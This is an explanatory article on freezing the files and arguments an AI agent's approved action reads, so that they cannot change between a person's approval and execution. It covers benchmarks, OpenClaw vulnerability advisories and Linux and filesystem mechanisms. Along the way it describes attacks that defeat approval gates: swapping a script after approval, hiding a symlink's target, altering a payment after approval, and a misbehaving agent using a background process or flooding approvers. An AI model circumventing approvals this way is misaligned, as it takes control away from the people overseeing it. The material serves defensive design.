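# Freezing the inputs of an AI agent's action when a person approves it

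## What does it mean to freeze an agent's action at approval?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and call online services. Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a risky step. Freezing the action at approval means copying the inputs the action will read, keeping the copy where nobody can alter it, and running the approved action from that copy instead of the originals.

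Without freezing, a script can change after a person approves the command that runs it. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to put a new version of a website online. The agent edits some files and then asks to run `sh ./deploy.sh`, which makes the computer's shell run the lines in the script deploy.sh. The *agent runtime*, the program that runs the AI model and carries out its actions, shows the developer an *approval request* with the command and a choice to allow or refuse it. The developer allows it, but the script's text changes just before it starts. The agent may have edited it while working on something else in parallel, a formatting tool may have rewritten it in the background, or a colleague may have saved a change to a shared folder. The shell then opens deploy.sh and runs the new text.

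The command is exactly the one the developer allowed, but one of its *inputs* has changed. An input is anything an action reads that affects what it does. Here it is the script, which sits in the *working tree*, the editable copy of a project's files that people, tools and agents all work on. The command contains only the script's path. A runtime can detect the change by comparing *digests* of the script. A digest is a short fingerprint of some bytes, computed with a function such as SHA-256, and it changes if even one character of the script does. GitLab's advisory database lists a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime. Its maintainers fixed the flaw in March 2026.

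Security engineers call the interval between checking something and using it, during which it can change, the *time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap*. The concept is much older than AI agents, and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition from a 1996 article on file access by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger. According to Rashidi's (2026) survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, *Mind the Gap* is the first study devoted to the gap in AI agents. Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 tasks, TOCTOU-Bench, and labelled 56 of them by hand as tasks in which an agent reads something in one step and relies on it in a later one, although it could have changed in between. These gaps lie between the agent's own tool calls, and no person approves anything.

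In one of their tests, the average gap between two such calls was 1.7 seconds, and fusing the calls into a single operation cut it to 0.07 seconds. That fix does not work for an approval request, where the check is a person looking at a screen and the use comes after a click. The person may take five seconds or much longer. Since a human decision cannot be shortened to a few milliseconds, the remaining option is to make changes during the gap harmless.

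### Three ways to handle a script that may have changed

Write S(t) for the contents of deploy.sh at time t. The developer has clicked, and the runtime is about to start the command.

It can run whatever is there now, which is S at the moment the shell opens the file, with no condition attached. This is ordinary behaviour, especially for *standing approvals*, the rules that let matching actions run later without asking again. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examines two coding-agent runtimes, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, in which these rules match the text of a command and record nothing about the content of any file. Even when a person approves a single action, what executes can sometimes change afterwards. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audits ten agent runtimes and measures how firmly an approval attaches to the action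 in the eight where this was possible. In four of those eight, something such as a stored history or a hook (a small program that the runtime calls at set points) could still alter what executes after the approval.

Or the runtime can check the script again before running it. It stores the script's digest at the time of the request, recomputes it just before execution, and stops if the two differ. OpenClaw now does this. According to its *Exec approvals* page, the runtime tries to tie an approval of a script to one local file and denies the run if that file has changed, though the check is best-effort. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. The system records the recipient and amount that the person confirmed, compares them with the request leaving the browser, and aborts if anything differs. *WebAgents* (2026) applies it to whole agent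 packages, which a user inspects before running. A hash ties the user's decisions to the exact package, and if the package no longer matches, the runner refuses to start it rather than silently using the newer version.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much a recheck helps. It describes a gate between an agent and the operating system. The first version took a digest of the *intent*, a structured description of the operation, but left out the file that the operation would run. An attacker could get approval, swap the file and have the swapped file executed. Adding a check of the file's bytes at execution raised the share of blocked attacks from 61.3% to 90.3%, over 31 cases that included edited files, forged approvals and reused ones. In a separate live test, two of seven tampering variants had deleted a decoy file before the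 fix, and none of the seven ran afterwards. The samples are small and Jing wrote the benchmark, but only the file check differed between the two versions, so it accounts for the improvement. A recheck still leaves a brief gap between the check and the run, which the next section discusses.

The remaining design is to run the frozen copy. The runtime captures C = S(t₀) at some early time t₀, stores C where no one can change it, and has the shell read C. Later edits to deploy.sh still go into the working tree but don't affect this run. After an edit, a recheck refuses the run and the user gets a new request, whereas a frozen copy lets the run go ahead with the older text. If the colleague's late edit fixed a bug, the run still deploys the bug.

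Freezing aims to ensure that *the run reads only bytes that the runtime captured before the person decided*. Hossen states a similar property for repository files, that the run reads only content the approval is bound to. Hossen adds that, in practice, the program that executes must read the exact content the checker verified, for example by running from the verified snapshot.

A frozen copy of an agent's action has to include the files its command depends on as well as the command itself. The reference system that Kodathala and colleagues built, a gateway on a separate machine, stores each tool call in a standard form, builds the approval request from the stored form, has the user's phone sign its digest, and executes only the stored version. Across 27,108 scripted trials, it stopped substitutions of one call for another, which approvals without such binding allowed every time. But they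 define a call as the tool, its arguments and some context such as the session and the time. For the developer's request, that is little more than the command `sh ./deploy.sh`, and a gateway could preserve that command exactly without preserving any of the script.

An alternative to a private copy is to lock the original. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes something like this for skills, the packages of instructions and code that an agent loads to learn a task. Once an agent has loaded a skill, it cannot edit that skill for the rest of the session. Any attempt is logged and sent to a person, and an edit that the person allows produces a new skill, which needs verification before the next session. Without this rule, an agent could load a verified skill and rewrite it in place, leaving the label "verified" on text that nobody had verified. But the rule restrains only the agent,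 and in the deploy.sh case the formatter or the colleague could also change the file. A lock that stopped them too would hold up everyone's work until the developer answered. With a private copy, they can all keep editing the original.

### Why the copy has to exist before the request appears

If the runtime copies the script when the user clicks to approve, and runs that copy, later changes to the script can't affect the action. But the script can still change after the request is displayed and before the user clicks. Suppose that deploy.sh at first uploads the site to a test server, and that the request shows the script's text along with the command.

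| Time | Event | If the runtime copies at the click | If the runtime copies before display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent asks to run the script | The screen shows the live file: test server | The runtime copies the file and shows the copy: test server |
| 14:00:20 | A colleague's edit points the script at the public server | The screen still shows the test server | The screen still shows the test server, and so does the copy |
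| 14:00:40 | The developer clicks "allow" | The runtime copies the file: public server | The copy stays as it was |
| 14:00:41 | The script starts | The site goes to the public server | The site goes to the test server |

In the third column, the runtime froze a copy of the wrong text. It took the digest after the edit, so the stored digest matches the bytes that ran, and someone reading the log later would find what looks like a valid approval of the public upload.

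The safe order is therefore to copy the inputs, display the action from that copy, let the person approve it, and run it from the same copy. This wastes some work, because the runtime also copies inputs for requests that the person refuses.

"Display from the copy" is the step that a programmer could most easily get wrong. A runtime might copy the file at 14:00:00 and then read the live file again to fill the approval window. If the file changes between the two reads, the window shows text that differs from the copy. A similar mismatch can occur when the window shows only the command and the developer opens deploy.sh in an editor to read it. The editor shows the working tree, so if the file was edited after the copy was made, the developer reviews one version and approves another. The only fix is for the approval window to include the frozen text.

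The agent's description of the script can't replace the stored copy either. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers in a case where a user asks for a report to be emailed to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden recipient and omits that recipient from its description. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card built from the stored call. Over a wider set of attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%, but the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the result is evidence about where the displayed text should come from but offers little evidence about how attentive a tired developer would be.

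Freezing protects only against changes made after the runtime captures the inputs. Suppose an agent reads deploy.sh at 13:50, a colleague edits it at 13:55, and the runtime captures it at 14:00. The frozen copy then contains a change that the agent didn't take into account when it proposed the command. Lilienthal and Hong studied this kind of gap, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the browser version of it to the time a model needs to work out its next step while the page keeps changing. A person who reads the frozen text may spot the problem, but freezing alone only preserves it.

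### What freezing leaves to the person

A frozen copy fixes which bytes run, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has read them or that the action is wise. A developer can approve a 300-line script without reading it. Kodathala and colleagues say their system does not defend against a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that was truthfully displayed. Even with their full design in place, an agent that bombarded a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

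The copy also fixes only the run's inputs, not its effects. OpenClaw's documentation warns that an approved command can still change any files that its permissions allow, and the same would be true of a command started from a frozen script. A frozen deploy.sh will upload to a server that has changed since the capture, a problem covered in a later section. Standing approvals fit badly with freezing. A rule that allows `sh ./deploy.sh` for the next month covers versions of the script that nobody has written yet, so, as Hossen points out, there is no snapshot to pin it to.

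### Snapshots for undoing are a different thing

Several coding agents already take snapshots around the time of approval, but the snapshots don't freeze the action. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* page describes a typical arrangement, in which the program records the complete state of the project in a hidden Git repository when the user approves a tool that modifies files. Tabnine's command-line agent does so slightly earlier, while the request is still waiting for an answer. That timing is nearly right for an approval snapshot, but the snapshot is for restoring files afterwards, and the approved tool runs on the live project.

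An undo snapshot taken at 14:00:00 would contain the harmless version of deploy.sh, but it would not stop the shell from opening the edited one. The developer could then restore every file in the project, and the site would still be on the public server. Some undo snapshots don't even cover all the file changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not track changes made by shell commands, and running a script is a shell command. The *Checkpoints* page for Cline, another coding agent, presents snapshots as a reason to review less before approving, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". That seems about right for edits inside a project folder, but it is clearly wrong for a deployment, a payment or a sent email.

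*Shall We Approve?* (2026) takes the undo approach furthest. Its system saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment with its own files), runs the proposed command inside with the network switched off, and asks an approver to judge the recorded effects rather than the action's inputs. If the approver refuses, the system restores the snapshot.

A single Git snapshot could in principle both support undo and freeze the script. The runtime would take the snapshot before showing the request and show the script from it. On approval, it would unpack the snapshot into a separate directory that nobody else could write to and run `sh ./deploy.sh` there.

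## Why run a frozen copy of a script instead of checking the original again?

Rechecking the original takes less storage than keeping a frozen copy. The runtime stores only a digest (32 bytes for SHA-256) and leaves the file where it was, so the script runs in its usual surroundings. After the developer approves the action, the runtime hashes deploy.sh again and, if the digests match, starts the shell with the path `./deploy.sh`.

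The runtime gives the shell a path, not the text it has just checked. The shell then reads whatever file is at that path, so an edit made between the runtime's reading and the shell's takes effect unnoticed. The times below are invented, but this order of events is possible on any ordinary computer.

| Time | Runtime and shell | Text of deploy.sh |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.000 | The runtime records the digest and displays the request | Uploads to the test server |
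| 14:00:40.000 | The developer clicks "allow" | Test server |
| 14:00:40.002 | The runtime hashes the file again and the digests match | Test server |
| 14:00:40.003 | The runtime starts the shell | Test server |
| 14:00:40.004 | The shell is still loading | An edit switches the upload to the public server |
| 14:00:40.006 | The shell opens ./deploy.sh and begins to read | Public server |

The recheck has cut the gap from forty seconds to four milliseconds. Whether that is short enough depends on who edits the script. If colleagues and formatting tools saved deploy.sh once a minute at random moments, which is a lot for one script, a save would fall in the gap for about one approval in 15,000. A recheck seems good enough for such accidents. But a program written to swap the script can do better than chance by watching for the shell to start. A misbehaving agent could do this through a process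 it has left running in the background.

The gap can also last much longer than the table suggests. Bash, a common shell, reads a script in pieces as it executes it, so an editor that overwrites the file in place can change lines that bash has not reached yet. If deploy.sh builds the site for six minutes before uploading it, bash could run a changed upload line long after the recheck had passed. An editor that saves by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one doesn't affect the running script, because bash still has the old file open.

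### OpenClaw's approvals in early 2026

Within about seven weeks, OpenClaw's maintainers ran into most of the ways a recheck can go wrong. The first case involved a command's working directory rather than a file's contents. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026), version 2026.2.24 could reach that directory through a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another location. If someone changed the link between the approval and the run, the approved command started in a different directory. Version 2026.2.25 fixed this.

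A later flaw was that an approval covered the words `sh ./script.sh` but nothing inside the script. NVD's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026) is the flaw's official record in the US government's vulnerability database, and GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) gives the history of the repair. On 7 March the maintainers added a check for shell scripts and a small set of other interpreters. A day later they found in their own review that the runtime still recorded nothing about scripts started with Bun or Deno, two programs that execute JavaScript. On 9 March they released what the advisory describes as a complete fix, in version 2026.3.8.

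The recheck covered only scripts run by interpreters that the code preparing the approval recognised. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), from a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how that code did not recognise tsx or jiti, which run TypeScript, and so recorded no script file for those commands. With no file to compare, the runtime skipped the recheck and ran the command. This second flaw, CVE-2026-32978, would have been harmless if the runtime had treated a missing record as a failed check.

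The fix in version 2026.3.11 reversed that default. When a command starts an interpreter, OpenClaw now refuses an approved run unless it can identify exactly one local file to check. OSV's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) covers a related flaw, fixed in the same version, in commands for which no exact file could be found. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-41360* describes a gap that remained until version 2026.4.2. The check covered `pnpm exec` but missed local scripts started through the closely related `pnpm dlx`, a package manager's command for running tools.

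The April flaw was in OpenClaw's preflight validator, which inspects a script before execution. The validator confirmed that the script's path led to a file inside the workspace, then looked up the path again to read the script. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gj9q-8w99-mp8j* (2026), someone could swap the file between the two lookups, so that the validator analysed a file that had never passed the workspace test. Version 2026.4.10 fixed the flaw. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2004), Dean and Hu already treated it as well known that a privileged program should not test whether a user may access a file and then open it as a separate step.

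The severity scores are a poor guide to this problem. Both March flaws let a rewritten script run under an old approval, yet VulnCheck, the company that registered them, gave the first 5.3 out of 10 and the second 9.4, according to NVD and OSV's *CVE-2026-32978* (2026).

OpenClaw's official documentation describes scripts as only "best-effort bound to one concrete local file snapshot". Despite the word "snapshot", the runtime compares the file rather than running a stored copy. It checks the program that runs the script in a similar way. It records the program's real location, hashes the program if it is writable, and stops the run if a new program of the same name appears earlier in the search path.

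Refusing every command that involves more than one file can also block ordinary work. OpenClaw denies package scripts, for example, so a person may not be able to approve `npm run deploy`. The documentation's advice for such commands is to use a sandbox or a separate machine, put them on a trusted list, or run them in "full" mode. That last option removes the incomplete check altogether, because "full" mode runs commands without asking.

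When a command will run on a separate machine, OpenClaw prepares one standard description of it, including the working directory and session, and stores that with the approval. It later executes the stored version, and the run fails if the caller has changed any of it in the meantime. For the script file, OpenClaw does a recheck instead of keeping a frozen copy, and all the March flaws were in that recheck.

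### What went wrong with system-call wrappers

Operating-system developers had this argument nearly twenty years earlier. To open a file or connect to a network, a program must make a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. In the 2000s, antivirus products and several research systems enforced security rules with wrappers, code that intercepted each system call, inspected its arguments and either blocked the call or let the kernel carry it out. A wrapper seemed an ideal place to check calls because none could bypass it.

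*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that many of the checks these wrappers make can be bypassed. Some arguments, such as process numbers, travel with the call, so the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy. Others, such as file paths and network addresses, stay in the program's own memory, and the call contains only a pointer to them. The wrapper follows the pointer, copies the argument and approves it. Then the kernel follows the same pointer and makes a second copy. If another thread of the program changes the memory in between, the kernel uses a different argument from the one the wrapper approved.

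Watson tested three wrapper systems, and in one of them, 16 of the 23 wrappers available for Unix systems had at least one such weakness. In the fastest system, the gaps lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or two to five microseconds on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine. In another system, with a monitoring tool for the `sudo` command, the gap was over 430,000 cycles, or about 0.13 milliseconds. The attacks succeeded every time in both, and Watson found no measurable difference in how hard they were. Watson's attacks wrote to memory rather than swapping a file, so these timings don't carry over directly to deploy.sh. But they are a reason to doubt that making a recheck faster would make it safe against a deliberate attacker, because four milliseconds is thirty times as long as Watson's longest gap.

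Watson reviews several remedies. One developer made the program's memory read-only during a call, which caused faults in innocent programs that kept other data in the same place. Another copied the arguments to a reserved part of the program's memory, but the program's threads could reach that too. A third design had the kernel keep its own copy of the arguments and made both the wrapper and the kernel read from it, which worked against changed values but slowed every call. The code that checks the data and the code that uses it must read the same copy, and the program under inspection must not be able to reach that copy. Linux's audit system already followed this rule. In *System call audit* (2008), on the Linux kernel mailing list, the developer David Woodhouse explained that the kernel copies the content into its own space, then audits that copy and acts on it, because "Auditing one thing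 and then acting on another would be simply broken."

Copying the argument is still not enough when the argument is a name. Watson distinguishes races in which the attacker changes a value from races in which the value stays the same but its meaning changes. A path is the typical example of the second kind, because the text `./deploy.sh` can stay the same while the file it refers to changes. OpenClaw's first March flaw was of this kind, since its approval recorded the command accurately but the command contained only a name. Two research systems that Watson cites, Ostia and Plash, avoid the problem for files by having a monitor open the file and pass the opened file to the program, which then never looks up the name.

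### Freezing one script on Linux

A runtime on Linux can freeze deploy.sh with tools that the system already has. It first opens the file, once, and the kernel returns a *file descriptor*, a number that keeps referring to the opened file even if someone renames it or points the path elsewhere. The runtime can then use the descriptor to check where the file really is and whether it is an ordinary file inside the project. A runtime that instead resolves the path, approves the location and then opens the file by name has the same flaw as OpenClaw's in April. Since 2020, Linux has also had a call, `openat2`, that lets a program tell the kernel to refuse to open any path that leaves a given folder or passes through a link.

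Hashing the file through a descriptor and giving the shell the same descriptor protects against renamed files and redirected links, but not against an editor that overwrites the file in place, because a descriptor refers to a file and not to its contents at a given moment. The runtime therefore has to copy the bytes. If someone writes to the file during the copy, the copy may mix old and new text. This is more a nuisance than a danger, since the developer will see the mixed text in the request, and the runtime can compare the file's size and modification time before and after copying and start again if they differ.

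Next, the copy has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Setting it to read-only does little, because coding agents often run under the developer's own account, and the account that owns a file can make it writable again. One solution is a small service that runs under a separate account and keeps the copies in a folder only it can write to. The folder needs protection too, because a process that can write to it could delete the copy and put a different file under the same name.

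The other solution needs no second account. Since 2014, Linux has let programs create sealable files in memory with the call `memfd_create`. Such a file has no name in any folder. After writing the script into the file, the runtime adds seals that forbid writing, growing, shrinking and any change to the seals. Nobody can remove a seal, not even the runtime. The kernel also rejects the write seal while any process has the file mapped into its memory with shared write access, so no process can change the script through an earlier mapping.

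Linux can protect a copy on disk with fs-verity, which several file systems have supported since 2019. When a program turns it on for a file, the kernel makes the contents permanently read-only and builds a tree of hashes over them. The kernel checks every later read against that tree, so it also catches changes made directly on the disk. The program can also get the digest of the whole file without reading it again. But fs-verity doesn't stop someone with access to the folder from replacing the file with another of the same name, so the runtime has to keep its file descriptor open or compare the digest of the file it opened with the approved one.

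The runtime computes the digest and fills the approval window only after making the copy, and it uses the copy for both. The approval request already requires this order. After the person clicks to approve, the runtime starts the shell on the copy's file descriptor, for instance with `sh /proc/self/fd/3`, where `/proc/self/fd` is a folder in which Linux lists a process's open files. Feeding the text to the shell in place of keyboard input would also work for some scripts, but a script that asks its user a question would read its own next line as the answer.

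Container systems such as Docker use a program called runc to start containers. In February 2019 its maintainers disclosed CVE-2019-5736, a flaw that let a process inside a container overwrite the runc program on the host. They fixed it by having runc copy itself into a sealed memory file at startup and continue from the copy, so that a hostile container could reach only the copy. This mechanism has been used on ordinary servers for years. An agent runtime would use it to protect a single run rather than the original file.

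None of this stops an administrator, who can alter another account's files or read any process's memory. On some systems, a process can also use the debugging interface to interfere with other processes running under the same account. A runtime meant to withstand a hostile agent should therefore also start the approved command under a different account from the agent's.

### Why the request must name a link's target

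The runtime has to find out where a path leads before it displays anything. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 study by the cloud-security company Wiz, had six coding assistants edit an innocent-looking settings file that was a symbolic link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that may log in to the machine. All six followed the link in some form. Cursor and Google's Antigravity displayed the link's name and wrote to its target. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a shell configuration file, but the prompt showed the user only an edit to project_settings.json.

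Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer wrote the change to disk and then offered to undo it, and Augment didn't ask at all. The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks with the technique. It adds that the security firm Adversa AI had published the same pattern in May, also against six coding agents, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that Claude Code had started warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's table, which lists a later version, 2.1.42, for Claude Code. Anthropic's argument about trust would be stronger if the prompt had named the right file, because a user can take responsibility for an edit to a login file only if the request mentions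 that file.

Wiz recommends resolving links before display and warning when the real target is outside the workspace. For a script that the runtime only reads, copying through a descriptor already does most of this, because the developer sees the text that the link led to. An edit is harder because it must change a live file, not a copy. The runtime can still fix which file the edit will reach by opening the target when it builds the request, displaying its real location, and later writing through the same descriptor. If someone has replaced the file by then, the edit goes into the old version and is lost, so a comparison just before writing is still useful for edits.

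### What breaks when a script runs from a copy

Many scripts depend on their own location. Shell scripts often begin with `cd "$(dirname "$0")"`, which moves to the folder in the path used to start the script. If a frozen copy is started as `/proc/self/fd/3`, this line moves to the kernel's list of the process's open files, and a later line that runs `./build.sh` fails. Python looks for modules first in the script's folder, and Node.js looks for neighbouring files relative to the file that imports them, so importing a helper stored beside the original script also fails or, in an unlucky case, loads a different module with the same name.

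The frozen copy can still run under the script's original name. A shell can take a script's text and name as arguments, as in `sh -c "<text>" ./deploy.sh`, and then reports the old path when the script looks up its own name. Linux limits a single argument to 128 kilobytes, which is enough for most deployment scripts. Alternatively, the runtime can give the command a private view of the file system in which the frozen copy appears at the original path, so the script runs as it normally would.

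If the frozen copy of deploy.sh runs with its old path restored, it will find the live `lib.sh` next to it, which someone may have edited since the approval. Failing with "file not found" was safer. Until the runtime also freezes the files a script reads, which can be many, the safer options are to let such scripts fail or to refuse them in advance, as OpenClaw does. Freezing a single file is enough only for a script that depends on no other files, and it is unclear how common those are in real projects.

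### What a recheck does better

When a recheck fails, the developer learns that deploy.sh changed while the request was on the screen. This is useful because the colleague's edit may have been a repair, or it may be the first sign that something is tampering with the project. With a frozen run, the developer gets no such signal and may not find out for days that the colleague's fix never went out.

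Rechecking the original can repeatedly block a script in a busy project. If a formatter rewrites deploy.sh on every save, or three agents are working in the same folder, the digest can change during every request, so the developer keeps approving the same script without getting it to run. Any edit changes the digest, whether it adds a new server address or a blank line.

A runtime can run the frozen copy and still notify the developer that the original has changed. When the developer clicks, the runtime compares the copy with the live file and, if they differ, offers a choice between running the approved text and reviewing the new one. An edit made in the few milliseconds after that comparison matters little, because the developer only misses a notice and the approved text still runs.

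The best case for rechecking applies to the whole action, not only to files. Kumar, in *Loopjacking* (2026), studies agent products that use a person's approval of one operation for another. Under Kumar's rule, an approval may release an operation only if the complete operation, at the moment of use, is materially the same as the one the person reviewed, and the approval is still valid for that user and task. To apply the rule, the system needs a full description of the action, including the tool and every argument that matters, the target and kind of effect, who asked and in which task, who approved and under which policy, when the approval expires, and whether anyone has already used it. A digest covers the same description that the person saw.

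Just before execution, after parsing the action and filling in all defaults, the system rebuilds the description from what is about to run. It rejects the run if the approval has expired or belongs to another task. If the operation has materially changed, it either rejects the run or asks for approval again. It also rechecks the current policy. Then it marks the approval as used and releases the action in one indivisible step, so the approval can't be used twice, and writes a record.

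Kumar tested what happens without such a comparison, using harmless stand-ins for real payments. In Agno AgentOS, a platform for hosting agents, an administrator approved a transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The user who had requested it could then change it to a transfer of 2,000 units to another destination. This worked in all five attempts on each of seven releases. Twelve versions of LangGraph Agent Server, another hosting platform, allowed a similar change, but only under a custom policy that let someone other than the approver update a pending task. A different policy prevented it. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, keeps a record of each approved call. It rejected every altered call, in three attempts on each of two versions, and ran unaltered calls normally. OpenClaw version 2026.2.23 displayed only part of a shell command but ran all of it. The next version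 checked the whole command.

These are small tests by one researcher, who chose the products to illustrate different failures and says that nobody has independently reproduced the results. They show that the comparison works on the tested cases and doesn't block legitimate actions. However, none of them changed a file that an approved command reads, which is a different problem from changing an argument. The amount and destination of a transfer are in the system's own memory, so if the system dispatches the same object that it compared, there is no gap between the check and the action. With deploy.sh, the system reads the file to compare it and the shell reads it again to run it, so the file can change in between. Kumar's word "materially" is also easier to apply to a payment than to a program. Anyone can list the fields that matter in a transfer, but deciding whether two versions of a shell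 script do the same thing requires understanding both.

However, a script frozen on Monday can still be run on Friday, by someone else, or more than once. Freezing keeps the bytes from changing but doesn't ensure that the approval still applies, so a runtime that freezes scripts still needs most of Kumar's comparison. The digest of the frozen copy becomes one more field in the description. Before the run, the runtime checks that the approval is unused, unexpired and meant for this task, then starts the shell on the copy with that digest. That copy cannot change between the comparison and the start.

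## How is a whole working directory frozen at one instant?

A frozen `deploy.sh` that runs under its old path still reads the live `lib.sh` beside it. Copying the whole project folder before the request appears would capture both files, but an ordinary copy duplicates every byte, and a web project with its installed packages can take up gigabytes. The files can also change during the copy. Copy-on-write storage avoids duplicating the data up front, and a few systems that use it also capture every file at the same instant.

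### Copy-on-write, block by block

A filesystem stores a file in blocks, commonly 4 kilobytes each, and keeps a list of where those blocks are on the disk. Suppose deploy.sh fills four blocks, A, B, C and D. To clone it, the filesystem creates a second file with its own list, which points to the same four blocks. Then a colleague changes a line in block C of the original. The filesystem writes the new version of that block, C′, to a free place on the disk and updates the original's list. It leaves C where it is because the clone's list still points to it.

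| Step | Blocks of deploy.sh | Blocks of the clone | Blocks stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cloning | A B C D | none | 4 |
| After cloning | A B C D | A B C D | 4 |
| After the edit | A B C′ D | A B C D | 5 |

An ordinary copy would have taken eight blocks from the start. Many editors rewrite the whole file when they save, so a one-line edit can also end up taking eight blocks. Most of the saving therefore comes from the thousands of files in a project that nobody changes while the request is open. Apple's manual page *CLONEFILE(2)* warns that overwriting a shared block needs new space, so on a full disk a save can fail even though the file hasn't grown.

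### Cloning file by file can tear the copy

Linux programs clone a file with a kernel request called FICLONE. According to the Linux man-pages' *FICLONE(2const)*, cloning is atomic with regard to concurrent writes, so a program can get a consistent copy of a file without a lock. A cloned script therefore won't mix text from before and after a single write. Cloning works only within one filesystem, and only if that filesystem can share blocks between files. Btrfs and XFS can, but ext4, the default on many Linux installations, can't. A clone can also capture an incomplete save, because an editor may save a file in several writes. If an editor empties a file and then writes the new text in three pieces, a clone taken after the second piece will be missing the third.

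FICLONE clones one file at a time, so a tool that freezes a project has to clone each file in turn. Suppose deploy.sh reads the server's address from deploy.conf. The old script empties the folder on the server before it uploads, which does no harm because the old deploy.conf names the test server. A colleague who is moving the project to the public server changes the script to upload without emptying anything, and changes deploy.conf to name the public server. The colleague's tool saves both files while the runtime is copying.

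| Time | Event | Live script | Live configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.000 | The runtime clones deploy.sh | Old | Old |
| 14:00:00.001 | The colleague's tool saves deploy.sh | New | Old |
| 14:00:00.002 | The colleague's tool saves deploy.conf | New | New |
| 14:00:00.003 | The runtime clones deploy.conf | New | New |

The copy now pairs the old script with the new configuration, a combination that never existed in the working tree, and running the script would empty the folder on the public server. Programmers call this a torn copy. Hashing the copy wouldn't reveal the problem, and the developer could catch it only by reading both files in the approval window and working out how they interact.

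A snapshot of the whole folder at any single instant would have captured both files old, both files new, or the old deploy.conf with the new version of the other file. That mixed pair is half of an edit, though it happens to be harmless here. If the tool had saved deploy.conf first, the folder would have held the dangerous pair for a millisecond, and an atomic snapshot could have captured it. An atomic snapshot guarantees that the copy matches a state the folder was really in, but that state may be partway through someone's edit.

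A runtime can also detect torn copies without any special filesystem by going through the folder twice. On the first pass, it records each file's time of last change and then clones the file. On the second, it checks the times again and looks for new or missing files. If nothing differs, no file changed between its two checks, so the copy matches the folder as it was between the passes. If something differs, the runtime starts again. It might never finish if a build is constantly writing output to the folder, so it would have to skip the output folders or give up after a few attempts.

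### Snapshots of a whole folder

Btrfs and ZFS can capture a folder in one step. A Btrfs *subvolume* looks like a normal directory, but the filesystem keeps a separate tree of records for it, with a single root. Btrfs' *Subvolumes* explains that taking a snapshot creates only a new copy of that root. Both roots lead to the same files and blocks until someone writes to either side. The snapshot captures deploy.sh and deploy.conf together, so no edit can happen after one is captured and before the other. It also includes every file in the subvolume, even those not committed to Git.

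According to the manual for Btrfs's subvolume command, a snapshot fails if the source is not a subvolume, so someone has to set up the project folder as one in advance. A snapshot also leaves out any subvolume inside the folder and shows an empty directory in its place. Administrators use this deliberately, for instance to keep log and database files out of a system rollback. If a project keeps its test database in a nested subvolume, the frozen copy would not include that database.

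Btrfs snapshots are writable unless the runtime creates them as read-only, and the owner can make a read-only snapshot writable again. The runtime should therefore keep the snapshot, like the copy of a single script, under an account that the agent can't use.

ZFS takes snapshots of units called *datasets*. According to OpenZFS's *zfs-snapshot.8* manual page, a snapshot includes all changes made by system calls that completed before it, and a recursive snapshot captures a dataset and everything beneath it at the same time. These guarantees are stronger than those of most file-copying tools, and they make ZFS a better fit for a project whose database sits in its own dataset.

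Users of ext4 can snapshot the whole disk volume, one level below the filesystem, with a Linux feature called device-mapper. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a branching filesystem for agents, lists two drawbacks of device-mapper snapshots. They need raw block devices, and reads get slower as snapshots stack up. The slower reads hardly matter when handling one approval at a time.

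On a Mac, the `clonefile` call can clone a whole folder, and according to Elliott, an Apple support engineer, the copy comes from a single instant. He explains in *Why is using clonefile for a folder strongly discouraged?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that the kernel blocks all changes to the source folder while it clones. The manual page doesn't mention this. It says the system clones a folder "as if each item was cloned individually", and it calls the function atomic only in the sense that the call creates all the new files or none of them. The manual strongly discourages cloning folders this way, and Elliott says the blocking is the reason. If the folder is large and other programs need it, the delay could in the worst case crash the system.

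Apple instead recommends copying functions that clone item by item, so they can produce a torn copy. Elliott considers cloning a folder fairly safe when the folder is isolated from other programs. An agent's project folder is far from isolated, since editors and build tools work in it, and it may hold tens of thousands of package files. A Mac runtime that relied on folder cloning would also rely on a forum answer for a guarantee that the manual doesn't make. Going through the folder twice seems safer, though slower.

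### What Git captures

A Git commit can serve as a frozen copy because Git identifies it by a digest of its contents, so it can't change once it exists. However, it contains only the files that someone has added to it. The command `git worktree` checks out a commit into a second directory, which lacks uncommitted edits and untracked files, such as a script that the agent wrote five minutes ago. `git stash` can include untracked files if the user asks for them, and it needs a further option to include files that the project tells Git to ignore. Ignored files often include installed packages and the file with the server's password, so a deployment run from a plain worktree may fail.

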